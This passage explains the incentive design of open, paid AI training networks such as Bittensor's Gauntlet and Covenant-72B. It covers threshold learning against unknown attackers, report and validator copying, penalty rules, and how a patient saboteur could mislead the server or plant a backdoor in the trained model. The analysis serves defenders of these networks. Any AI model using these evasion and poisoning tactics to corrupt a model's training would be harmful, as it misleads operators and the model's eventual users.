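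The reward must not exceed the deposits that the operator confiscates. Otherwise a player could profit by registering several machines, having them cheat and then exposing them. As with any late challenge, the operator also needs an earlier copy of the model to restore. Someone also has to estimate how much the coalition could gain. In a payment system, the value of the transactions limits that gain, but the value of a hidden backdoor depends on who will use the model and for what.

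### Learning what an attacker wants

In the original game of coding, the server knows how its attacker weighs damage against acceptance. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) removes this assumption. The server tries a range of thresholds and counts how often it accepts the reports at each one. It can't measure the error directly because it doesn't know the true value, but it can infer the error from the acceptance rate, because the curve linking acceptance probability to error at each threshold is the same whatever the attacker's utility.

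In the earlier example with two machines, the server's utility was 25 times the acceptance probability, minus the mean squared error. If the server accepts 807 of 1,000 rounds at a threshold of 6.75, the curve gives an error of 10.07, so the utility is about 10.1. The server repeats this calculation for the other thresholds and keeps the one with the highest utility.

Akbarinodehi and colleagues prove that this algorithm eventually finds a nearly optimal threshold. For thresholds between 2 and 10, by their formula, the server needs about 8.7 million rounds to be 95 per cent sure of coming within 1 of the best utility. The formula is cautious, since testing each of the nine whole-number thresholds 1,000 times would usually estimate each utility to within about 1. Even that takes 9,000 rounds, nearly half the length of the first Gauntlet training run. A second version of the algorithm saves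 time by dropping thresholds that are clearly worse than the others.

A server can't easily set aside thousands of training rounds for experiments, because each accepted report changes the model. Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning from Acceptance*, therefore count the utility lost in every round, compared with always using the best fixed threshold. Their server favours thresholds that have done well or that it has seldom tried, and tests more closely spaced thresholds around the promising ones. The average loss per round approaches zero, though possibly slowly. In a typical case covered by their theorem, the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes about eight times as many rounds.

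Both papers assume that the attacker considers only the current round. A more patient attacker could mislead the server while it was learning which threshold to use. In the example, the attacker could send absurd reports at every threshold below 10, which the server would reject. At a threshold of 10, the attacker could report a number 9 away from the truth, which the server would always accept. The server would conclude that 10 was the best threshold. Its utility would be 4.7 instead of 10.1, and the mean squared error would be 20.3 instead of 10.07.

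With nine thresholds and 1,000 rounds at each, the attacker would give up 8,000 rounds of payments for this, which might be worthwhile if training then continued long enough. The 2026 method keeps returning to other thresholds, so the attacker would have to keep giving up payments, but the proof doesn't cover this behaviour.

Both papers also assume that every attacker would rather have its reports accepted than rejected. A pure saboteur's reports are rejected at every threshold. The operator would notice the rejections, but knowing the saboteur's utility better wouldn't help, because no threshold would make the saboteur cooperate.

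### Cheating in networks that pay

Operators of open training networks describe several ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Two of these are copying another machine's report and sending the same report from several machines. Gauntlet assigned each machine its own data to expose both. Lidin and colleagues explain that copying was possible because every machine uploaded its report to online storage that all the others could read. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network that Gauntlet ran on, calls this "bucket copying" and attributes it to lazy participants. In the larger Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues gave a negative score to any machine that failed the test with assigned data.

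The validators who score the machines can copy too. A validator who repeats another's scores can agree with the consensus without testing any machines. *BT Consensus based Weights* models this as a repeated game in which copying is a form of tit-for-tat: a validator does in each round whatever another did in the previous one. This produces agreement, but not necessarily fair scores. If nine out of ten validators copied the tenth, each machine would seem to get ten checks but would get only one.

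These tricks are consistent with a rational attacker. A copier wants the network to accept the report and the training to continue, because otherwise the copier isn't paid. But the evidence is weak, because Lidin and colleagues describe the two tricks in Gauntlet without counting how often anyone tried them. Networks that pay for accepted work also attract people who want money, and their checks are designed to catch people who avoid work, so a saboteur who submitted useful reports for months and then planted a backdoor might never appear in these accounts.

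Lidin and colleagues point out that participants may send faulty reports while trying in good faith to earn more, so a harmful report doesn't prove malice. Payments can also change behaviour that isn't malicious. Quinque and colleagues report that an earlier Bittensor competition, which paid only the winner, encouraged participants to hoard their models. During the first half of Gauntlet's first run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that participants processed extra data to earn more. But the two runs used different training methods, which might also explain the difference.

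Rewards can influence an attacker only if they depend on what the attacker does. Lui and Sun found that this link was weak in Bittensor. Among the machines that did the work, pay had a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.3 with the network's trust score, and between 0.5 and 0.8 with stake. Even a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in pay, so a machine with a large stake might lose little by working badly. The trust score comes from the validators' votes, so it may not measure the quality of the work accurately.

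Some penalties also give saboteurs a new way to do harm. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the network that trained Covenant-72B withheld 95 per cent of the machines' pay between training runs and gave the rest to the top-ranked machine. If it detected any exploit or gaming, it withheld everything. This rule made cheating unprofitable, but a player who didn't care about money could have cheated openly to stop someone else's pay. The network's operator, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026 after a governance dispute, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*.

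### Evidence for a rational attacker

To test whether attackers respond to rewards, an operator could include calculations whose answers it already knows, vary the payment and the threshold at random, and measure the errors in the reports. In the earlier example with two machines, a rational attacker's error falls from 6.14 to 2.26 when the threshold is lowered from 6.75 to 2, while a saboteur has no reason to reduce its error.

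The test should run long enough to show whether people get used to the penalties. Azouvi and Hicks recall an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which nurseries fined parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later, and didn't return to their old habits when the nurseries abolished it. A participant might similarly treat a fine for false reports as the price of influence over the model.

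The operator also needs to compare what an attacker could gain from outside the network with what it could lose inside it. Suppose a player has deposited $5,000 and expects to earn another $10,000. If the operator has a 5 per cent chance of detecting one false report, the expected penalty is at most $750. A competitor who would pay $100,000 for a backdoor could easily persuade a greedy player to take that risk.

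Even strong evidence about typical attackers may not rule out a rare saboteur. If investigators studied 300 attackers chosen at random and all of them responded to rewards, as many as 1 per cent of all attackers might still be saboteurs. At that rate, the chance of at least one saboteur among 100 attackers would be about 63 per cent. One saboteur is enough to stop a round under the acceptance rule, so an operator who uses that rule needs a way to exclude saboteurs as well as evidence that most attackers respond to rewards. An operator whose rule tolerates t saboteurs needs only evidence that there are no more than t.
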